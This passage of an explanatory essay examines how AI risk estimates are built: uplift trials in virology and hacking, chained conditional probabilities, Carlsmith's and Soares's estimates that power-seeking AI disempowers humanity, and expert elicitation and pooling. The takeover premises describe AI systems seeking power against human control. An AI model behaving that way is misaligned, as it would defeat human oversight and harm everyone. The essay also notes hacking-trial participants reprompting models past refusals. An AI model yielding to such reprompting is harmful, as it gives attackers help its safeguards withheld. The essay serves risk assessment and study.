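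Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but no scientific instruction. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

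Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, AI would have appeared to help.

AI appeared more useful on the individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, where the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

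Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled results across tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

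### Five conclusions from one trial

A developer could put these results into a risk model in several ways. The table applies each one to the hand calculation for Righetti's scenario, which gives about 0.17% a year without AI. Only the share of science graduates who could succeed in the laboratory changes, starting from his 1%.

| Reading of the trial | Share of science graduates | Risk a year | Added risk |
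|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference, so no effect | 1% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Observed ratio of 0.79 | 0.79% | 0.17% | −0.01 points |
| Pooled ratio of 1.42 | 1.42% | 0.19% | 0.02 points |
| Upper end of either ratio interval, 2.62 | 2.62% | 0.24% | 0.06 points |
| Upper end of the difference, 7 points | 8% | 0.45% | 0.28 points |

The last row uses the difference between the two success rates instead of their ratio. A common method of calculating the interval from the counts gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Adding 7 points to a baseline of 1% gives 8%, while multiplying it by 2.62 gives only 2.62%. Using the ratio means assuming that AI helps in proportion to how many people would succeed anyway, while using the difference means assuming that it enables a fixed share of people to succeed. The trial can't show which assumption is right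 for a harder task on which only 1% would succeed without help.

The choice also affects whether the trial rules out Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points. The upper end of the difference is 7 points, which is below the threshold. But multiplying the control group's 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points.

The least informative reading of the trial is that it found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

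A rule that treats an insignificant result as zero uplift favours small trials, since a trial with ten participants would almost never produce a significant result. If a regulator instead required developers to use the upper end of the confidence interval as the uplift estimate, they would have a reason to run larger trials, because more participants usually narrow the interval. But a harmless model could then fail because nobody had paid for a large enough trial.

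### A hacking trial overtaken within months

RAND, a research organisation, ran a comparable trial in cybersecurity for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half of the participants were given access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

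AI's effect on completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so a difference could hardly have shown up there. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. It helped novices most with the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI giving them the basic skills and motivation to continue.

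Four weeks after the trial's results appeared, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a new test of the same challenges. The test used Claude Code, which lets a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself, with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models as of April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that contained almost no knowledge of hacking. A developer could have cited the original trial as evidence that AI gave little help with complete attacks.

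The second test had no human control group, and its targets had no active defenders, so it doesn't measure how many more real attacks would succeed. But an estimate using the original trial's success rates would have been badly out of date about three months after the last participant finished. Repeating the laboratory trial would take much longer. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

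### Skill, time and safeguards in the trials

Even with current models, a trial measures uplift only for people like those who take part. Biology PhDs account for most of the risk in Righetti's baseline, and the laboratory trial excluded anyone with their training. AI might help PhDs more than it helps novices because they can recognise a wrong answer, or less because they already know what to do. An analyst who applies the ratio measured in novices to everybody must assume these effects cancel out.

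The time allowed also matters. The hacking participants had eight hours, while the laboratory participants had at most 156 and couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions. Righetti's threshold allows three months, and Anthropic's 2025 threshold allowed attackers up to a year. A longer laboratory trial might have turned the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps into more completed workflows, but it might also have given the control group time to catch up.

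The trials also differed in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so an analyst can reasonably reduce the measured uplift to account for those filters. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. Those refusals had already lowered the measured uplift, so a developer that reduced a figure from such a trial for the same safeguards would count them twice.

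## Breaking a scenario into conditional steps

Whichever baseline an analyst chooses, the estimate needs two probabilities that an attack succeeds, one with AI and one without. Analysts usually divide the attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply these probabilities. How they divide the attack can change the result severalfold, even when they agree on the facts.

### Chains and alternative routes

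The multiplication follows from the definition of a conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the share of the cases with A in which B also happens:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). With a third step, C, the same reasoning gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and so on for any number of steps. Each factor after the first is the chance of passing that step among attackers who have passed all the earlier ones.

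The earlier calculation for two ways into a network, a deceptive email and a software flaw, extends to any number of independent routes. Attackers fail only if every route fails, so

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

The estimate from a long chain is very sensitive to the value of each step. The table assumes one serious attempt every hundred years and a limit of 0.2% a year.

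| Steps | Chance at each step | Chance that the attack succeeds | Risk a year | Verdict at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.11% | Pass |
| 10 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.35% | Fail |
| 5 | 80% | 32.8% | 0.33% | Fail |

Few experts could say confidently whether attackers pass a given step 80% or 90% of the time, but over ten steps the higher figure makes the result about three times as large. The number of steps can also affect the estimate. If an analyst merges ten steps at 80% into five pairs, attackers should pass each pair 64% of the time, which leaves the total at 10.7%. But an expert who is asked about a pair as a single step may still say 80%, which would raise the total.

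### Why chains often come out too low

A common mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities. Suppose that 20% of criminal groups can write a certain kind of malware and 25% of all groups can hide malware from security software. Multiplying these gives 5%. But similar skills help with both tasks, so perhaps 80% of the groups that can write the malware can also hide it. The correct result is then 20% × 80%, or 16%.

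Analysts can also forget that attackers try again or find another way. If an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of ten steps, the chance of passing all ten is about 0.1%. If the attacker can try each step three times and the tries are independent, the chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of passing all ten rises to 26%. Real tries are rarely independent, since someone who lacks the skill for a step will fail it every time. The general formula also has a separate factor for attempts per actor, so an analyst who allows for retries within a step could count some of them twice. A reviewer should ask whether each probability refers to a single try or to everything the attacker would do before giving up.

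The least obvious mistake is to ignore a cause that affects several steps. Suppose an attack has six steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 95% of the time, and the other half pass each step 50% of the time. About 73.5% of the skilled attackers complete the attack (0.95⁶) and 1.6% of the others do (0.5⁶), so about 37.5% of all attackers succeed. An analyst who knows only that the average attacker passes a step 72.5% of the time would calculate 0.725⁶, or 14.5%.

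The product rule still holds here, but 72.5% is the right value only for the first step. Most of the attackers who fail that step are unskilled, so those who reach the second step are more skilled on average, and 79% of them pass it. The right values for the other four steps are 85%, 89%, 92% and 93%, and multiplying all six gives 37.5%. If an expert's estimates for equally hard steps don't rise from step to step, the expert may have been picturing the average attacker from the original group throughout.

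Ignoring differences in skill can lead an analyst to overestimate uplift while underestimating total risk. If AI raises the weaker half's chance of success at each step from 50% to 80% and does nothing for the skilled half, the true average chance of completing every step rises from 37.5% to 49.9%, or by 12 percentage points. Multiplying the average success rates at each step gives a rise from 14.5% to 44.9%, or 30 points, which is more than double the true uplift.

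One remedy is to estimate each skill level separately, as Righetti does with his three groups. Another is to put skill into the Bayesian network as a common cause of the steps it affects. Murray and colleagues also describe copulas, functions that make events more or less likely to occur together without changing the probability of each, but they left these out of the cyber models for simplicity. Each of their scenarios specifies one level of attacker, which removes some of the variation in skill. They don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they would expect more people to try when success is more likely. (Shared causes matter just as much when a developer multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards.)

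### Errors in the other direction

Leaving out a necessary step makes the result too high. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a probability of 80%, overlooking three of them raises the estimate from 10.7% to 21%. In Righetti's model, the parameter O covers the obstacles that attackers face outside the laboratory. Without it, the hand-calculated estimate would double from 0.17% to 0.34% a year in the baseline and rise from 1.4% to 3.8% with AI.

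Alternative routes can also share a step. Suppose that two routes both begin with a step that attackers pass 20% of the time, and that each then has its own step that they pass 50% of the time. Each route works 10% of the time, so the "at least one" rule would give 19%. But an attacker who fails the shared step fails on both routes, so the correct figure is 20% × (1 − 0.5²), or 15%. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps only once.

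Sometimes trying one route rules out another. In their example, an attacker can smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but the risk of exposure prevents the attacker from switching after choosing one. If an attacker similarly had to choose between the deceptive email (30%) and the software flaw (20%), the chance of getting in would be at most 30%, rather than the 44% from trying both independently.

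### SaferAI's rules for splitting an attack

Murray and colleagues start from the harm and work backwards to the events that it requires. They keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate it and the model has a place for each way in which AI might help. Several rules limit how far they go:

- They include a step only if the attack would fail without it. Steps that are merely useful to an attacker would lower the product even though the attacker could skip them.
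- A step has only two outcomes, success and failure. They avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.
- They leave out a step if it would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since that would count one obstacle twice.
- They don't split a step when there are good data on how often attackers achieve it but not on how they do so.

The rules about necessary steps and repeated obstacles protect against estimates that are too low. No similar rule protects against forgetting a necessary step, so catching the omission depends on the expert who reviews the model.

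To save experts' time, the team also didn't ask how much AI would raise any probability that was already above 85% in the baseline. This is reasonable for a single step, because a chance of 86% can rise by a factor of at most 1.16. But if five steps in a chain are at 86%, raising them all to 100% would multiply the result by 2.1. A reviewer should check how many steps in each chain are exempt.

According to Murray and colleagues, dividing a scenario into narrower steps makes each step easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a benchmark, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. They add that a detailed model shows which steps stop most attackers, and so where a safeguard or more research would help most. In the cyber study, for instance, they found that AI seemed to help more with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage than with the other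 eleven MITRE ATT&CK tactics.

Splitting a scenario into more steps takes more work and, beyond a certain point, makes the estimate less accurate. A detailed model can miss some pathways, and it can also combine answers that rest on different assumptions. One expert might estimate the chance of getting into a network while picturing a junior employee's stolen password, and another might estimate the next step while picturing an administrator's account. Multiplying their answers gives the probability of an attack that neither of them had in mind. The method each expert imagines matters less with a broader question, because they are all estimating the same outcome.

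Agreement on narrow questions can also be misleading. If experts give similar answers for every step but would give very different estimates of the overall risk, they probably disagree about which steps and connections belong in the model. The published range wouldn't reflect that disagreement, because the organisers chose the steps and connections.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument about long chains concerns AI takeover, for which there are no past cases at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on those before it. Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report and gave his own quick estimates for the same premises. They appear in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's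 “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
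| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

The totals differ by a factor of about 13. Premises 3 and 5, on how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain a failure, account for a factor of 5.3. If the two men agreed on those premises, their totals would differ by a factor of only about 2.5. Defenders of decomposition say its main benefit is that it shows where estimates disagree. Carlsmith says he offers numbers mostly to communicate his views and make disagreement productive, and SaferAI gives a similar reason for publishing its estimates.

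In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. A change of this size doesn't require a dramatic change of mind about any premise. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, which takes 65% to about 75% and 40% to 46%, is enough to double the total. (Replacing the single values with ranges also changes the result, which is a matter of how to combine estimates.)

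### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get answers that are far too low (quoted in Kaufman 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*). He says they use unconditional probabilities, or try to use conditional ones but don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. He also says they overlook other routes to the outcome and prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any conclusion towards zero by listing more stages.

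Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at about 2%. A 50% chance at each stage would give 1.6%. Trump won, but one surprising result can't show that the method is biased, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The criticism is more convincing on conditioning, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than forecasters thought, just as an attacker who has passed four steps is probably skilled.

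Yudkowsky also criticised Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing a body for later revival, would work. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of the many things that must go right. He replies that he did use conditional probabilities, that he knew of no alternative route with a significant chance, and that he had hoped for a high number. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed, and considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The first version of his estimate also included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

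Kaufman's evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often estimate what share of people will become customers by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a company can usually measure the steps and soon learn whether its estimate was right. Forecasters of an AI takeover can do neither, so the example supports decomposition mainly where there are data for each step.

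Soares argues that if someone tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps, their answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those figures, 4.4%. Soares worries that Carlsmith's answer came more from the number of premises than from the evidence. To check himself, he estimated a three-premise version of the argument and got 77%, against 69% with six. He thinks even 77% is probably too low.

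His check suggests that the bias exists but explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Doubling the number of premises lowered his answer by 8 points, but his answer and Carlsmith's differed by 64 points on the same six premises. Carlsmith's own three-premise version also gives about 5%, although this is weak evidence because he tried to make his versions consistent.

Soares also objects to building the chain from conditions for catastrophe rather than conditions for survival. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't happen. In Soares's version, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival.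 Carlsmith answers that the result depends on whether all three are necessary. For example, if humanity were certain to survive with all three and had an even chance otherwise, the chance of survival would be about 61%.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that the report should be framed around how to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how to avoid one. The report's current framing may lead readers to lower estimates.

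Carlsmith had listed most of these problems himself. He warns in the report that people may treat premises as less correlated than they are, that extra premises can drive the total down, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. He calls his total a lower bound for that last reason. In a discussion of the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. But he also points out that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks an analyst has to find how many separate uncertainties the question contains, and he doubts that AI takeover has fewer than three.

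Carlsmith and Soares agree that multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct. The critics have shown that people often supply the wrong numbers and that middling answers alone could produce a figure like 5%, but they haven't shown that 5% was wrong. The defenders have shown that breaking a scenario into steps makes a disagreement easier to locate, though the total can still be inaccurate.

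A developer that must keep its risk estimate below a numeric limit has an incentive to add steps to the scenario. Adding a few plausible obstacles, each with a 70% or 80% chance of being overcome, lowers the estimate and makes the analysis look more thorough. A reviewer can check for this by merging neighbouring steps, asking a new group of experts about the merged steps, and seeing whether the total rises.

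### Experiments on chains and categories

Psychologists have found that people who judge a chain of events as a whole tend to overestimate its probability. In experiments Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red than on one draw from a bag that is half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. People therefore also seem to underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternative routes occurs. These results support Carlsmith's warning about short arguments and suggest that a direct estimate isn't a neutral standard for judging a decomposed one.

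Describing a category in more detail also changes its judged probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

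Listing the parts of a category usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities and makes each one more vivid. For example, if "the attacker gets in" has a support of 3 and "the attacker fails" has 7, the judged probability that the attacker gets in is 3 / 10, or 30%. If naming deceptive emails, software flaws and bribed employees raises the support for getting in to 4.5, the judged probability rises to 4.5 / 11.5, or 39%, even though the attack is the same.

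In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths were due to natural causes. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Experts show the effect too. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain. Those who saw two possible diagnoses gave a 50% probability to everything else. Those who saw three more diagnoses by name gave those three and the remaining possibilities a total of 69%. Similarly, in experiments where branches were removed from fault trees, people didn't raise their estimate for "everything else" enough to cover the missing causes.

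An analyst can therefore raise or lower an estimate by choosing what to list. Naming many ways into a network raises the judged chance of success, and naming many ways to get caught lowers it. A reviewer can check whether the experts' questionnaire describes the ways in and the ways to get caught in similar detail.

The evidence on whether decomposition makes judgements more accurate is mixed. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that it helped people estimate very large, unfamiliar quantities but could make other estimates worse. In 1993, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found that it improved neither the accuracy nor the calibration of people's probability distributions. In 1996, Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues found a benefit when people judged an event under different conditions and the researchers took a weighted average of the answers, which lets some errors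 cancel out. A chain of conditional steps multiplies the probabilities instead, so errors in the same direction compound. If an expert's estimate is 10% too low at each of ten steps, the final probability is about 35% of the correct one.

None of these experiments involved anything like a ten-step attack that has never happened, so they don't show which method is better for catastrophic AI risk. Analysts could use both and compare the results. If the chain gives 0.1% a year and the direct estimate gives 1%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of three or more. A developer with a limit of 0.5% a year would then have to resolve the discrepancy before claiming to have met it.

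## Choosing experts and combining their answers

Someone has to estimate the probabilities that past cases can't supply, whether analysts multiply the probabilities of each step of an attack or estimate its total risk directly. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University contrasts the huge number of recorded cyberattacks with fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. She says that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge stops people from using biological weapons.

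Cybersecurity has better records of past attacks, but they don't show what attackers will do with more capable AI. According to Murray and colleagues, no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in the number of attackers or their success rate. Trials can measure some of these effects, but nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a foreign government. Analysts therefore rely on expert judgement for most parameters, and their estimates depend on which experts they ask and how they combine the answers.

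### How a structured elicitation runs

An expert elicitation is a procedure for turning people's judgements into numbers. SaferAI used one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The protocol's designers argue that experts are less overconfident when they choose a range and then rate their confidence in it than when they are asked for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%.

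The experts then meet to compare their numbers and reasons. In SaferAI's study they met online, and superforecasters (people with a strong record in short-term forecasting tournaments) led the discussion. Afterwards each expert revised their estimates alone, and the organisers pooled them.

Collecting estimates from experts is a lot of work. SaferAI's human panel estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which had ten quantities to estimate. The experts had to consider each quantity at five levels of AI capability, so each round involved up to 50 sets of estimates.

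Some answers contained apparent mistakes. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third of its baseline value with AI, probably because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they took the disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong. The correlation between disagreement and range width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so a narrow range didn't mean the same thing from every expert.

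### Who takes part

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The response rate was much lower for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk survey, which 46 of the 1,500 invited experts (about 3%) completed, according to the essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*. The institute had warned them that the survey would take 5 to 15 hours.

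Such a low response rate doesn't show in which direction the answers are biased, so the essay's claim that it makes the results nearly useless as a guide to what experts think seems too strong. Both people who worry about engineered pandemics and people who think the worry is overblown may be more willing than others to give up two working days. Selection bias is a more serious problem when a developer recruits the panel for its own model, because the developer can often guess what well-known experts will say before inviting them.

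Experts' estimates also vary with their training and age. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a study of 59 experts in which those trained as biological scientists often considered a bioweapons attack less likely than the others did. Experts over 50 considered one more likely than younger experts did. A panel of young biologists would therefore probably give a lower estimate than a panel of older security officials, even if the organisers had no preference about the result.

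The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 found a large gap between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussions with others of their own type, and revised them again after debates in mixed groups. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

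The organisers also had to decide who counted as an expert. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that only 14 of the tournament's 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and that eight of these were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly from people who already studied existential risk, so the group didn't represent biologists in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. The experts were closer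 on that question, but the two groups' similar overall accuracy gives an analyst little reason to prefer either group's estimate of catastrophe, even though the estimates differ by a factor of about six.

In Righetti's model, changing the panel had a smaller effect, but a limit of 0.8% a year would still fall between his estimate of 1.0% and his reviewers' median of 0.6%. There is some doubt about which figure is his, because the abstract on GovAI's website gives his own estimate as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, identical to his reviewers' medians. Those numbers may come from an earlier draft.

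### A capability that arrived five years early

The 46 experts in the 2025 biorisk survey were well qualified in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the 46 had a doctorate. The institute asked them and the 22 forecasters how the risk would change in 13 scenarios with more capable AI. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in several of these scenarios, including the one in which AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

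Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model already matched them when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested it in April 2025. AI could probably also already do something else the survey asked about, which was to give strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. Knowing a lot about viruses evidently doesn't help much in predicting AI progress. An analyst could ask biologists only what would follow from a capability, and use tests or other forecasters to establish when it arrives.

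The institute's later research casts doubt on the rise to 1.5%. If the median expert had correctly predicted their own reaction, people asked after April 2025 should have given answers closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Some months after that date, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly wider and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

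These were different panels, so this isn't a direct test. Some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result, or may have thought the virology test mattered less once a model had passed it and nothing terrible had happened. When answering a hypothetical question, people may also exaggerate how much they would change their minds. Both 0.3% and 1.5% are medians from Forecasting Research Institute surveys, so a developer could cite the lower figure and a critic the higher one for a model that passes the test.

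The panel's answers also varied widely around the 0.3% median. A quarter of the 77 experts answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range. If the limit were 0.5% a year, the median would fall below it, but a quarter of the panel would still put the risk at double the limit or more.

Parry and colleagues also tested the panel's accuracy. They asked every member to predict what share of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial would complete the three core tasks, before the trial's results came out.

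| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who had the most relevant laboratory knowledge, were the least accurate. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard these tasks are for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

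Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents gave new estimates, knowing the result of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the answers were much closer together. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from evidence and how much from conformity.

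### Language models as experts

For the scenarios without a human panel, SaferAI gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. To check this method, SaferAI also used it on the ransomware scenario that the nine humans had estimated.

For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities with no upper bound, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. The model multiplies these quantities, so the differences compound. If two of them are 70% lower, the product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it would otherwise be. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

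Nobody knows which panel was right. The humans' average depended heavily on a few very high values, and Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' estimates tended to be close to those of the more conservative humans. But if the humans were closer to the truth, the eight scenarios without a human panel may understate the risk severalfold.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one language model wrote all five sets of answers. In some cases they gave lower estimates of how much an AI would help attackers when it could solve a harder task, even though the instructions specified that it could solve all the easier ones too.

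In the two scenarios where current AI appeared to reduce the risk, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but much of the fall may come from the shape of the ranges. Suppose that the baseline damage per attack is most likely $2 million, but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million. Using the PERT formula, the mean is

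(1 + 4 × 2 + 30) / 6 = $6.5 million

Now suppose that a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely damage to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $5 million. The mean becomes

(1.5 + 4 × 2.5 + 5) / 6 = $2.75 million

The best guess has risen by a quarter, but the mean has fallen by more than half. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the best guesses and ranges as well as the means.

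Simulated experts are quick to query, so a developer could try many personas and prompts and report only those that gave the lowest risk estimates. Doing this with human experts would take months, and the people involved would notice. A reviewer could rerun the estimates with several other language models and newly written personas to see how much the result changes.

### Five answers and three averages

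Even when everyone accepts the panel, the organisers still have to choose a pooling rule. Suppose that five experts estimate the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 11.21% / 5, or about 2.2%. The geometric mean multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root:

(0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 10)^(1/5) ≈ 0.25%

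With a limit of 1% a year, the model would pass under the median and the geometric mean but fail under the arithmetic mean. How much a single expert can change the result also depends on the rule.

| Rule | All five answers | Without the 10% answer | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

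The arithmetic mean follows from probability theory if exactly one of the five experts is right and each is equally likely to be right. SaferAI pools estimates in this way, since its simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, for each run. Also, if experts estimate the probabilities of two scenarios that can't both happen, the arithmetic mean of their totals equals the sum of the two arithmetic means, which isn't generally true of medians or geometric means. But in the example, nearly 90% of the arithmetic mean comes from one expert, so a developer could reduce the estimate sevenfold by not inviting that person.

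The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts have roughly the same evidence and tend to be wrong by a factor, such as three times too high or too low. Analysts often apply it to odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference for small risks (0.26% in the example). Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a method based on averaging the logarithms of odds predicted geopolitical events better than simple averages did. Their method also pushed the pooled forecast further from 50%, which would make a small risk smaller, and nobody can test whether that would be right for catastrophes. The geometric mean's main weakness is that it is very sensitive to tiny answers, so one expert who says zero brings the result to zero, whatever the other four say.

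The median is the hardest for one expert to manipulate, and a typing error rarely affects it. Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute report medians. However, if the two most worried experts in the example had both said 50%, the median would still be 0.1%. This is a serious drawback when a minority might know about a danger the others have missed.

The result also depends on whether the organisers average the experts' parameters before or after multiplying them. Suppose one expert expects ten attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and another expects one attack a year with a 10% chance. Both expect 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the organisers average each parameter first, they get 5.5 attacks with a 5.5% chance of success, or about 0.3 successful attacks a year, roughly three times either expert's estimate. SaferAI avoids this problem by taking all the parameters in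 a run from the same expert.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

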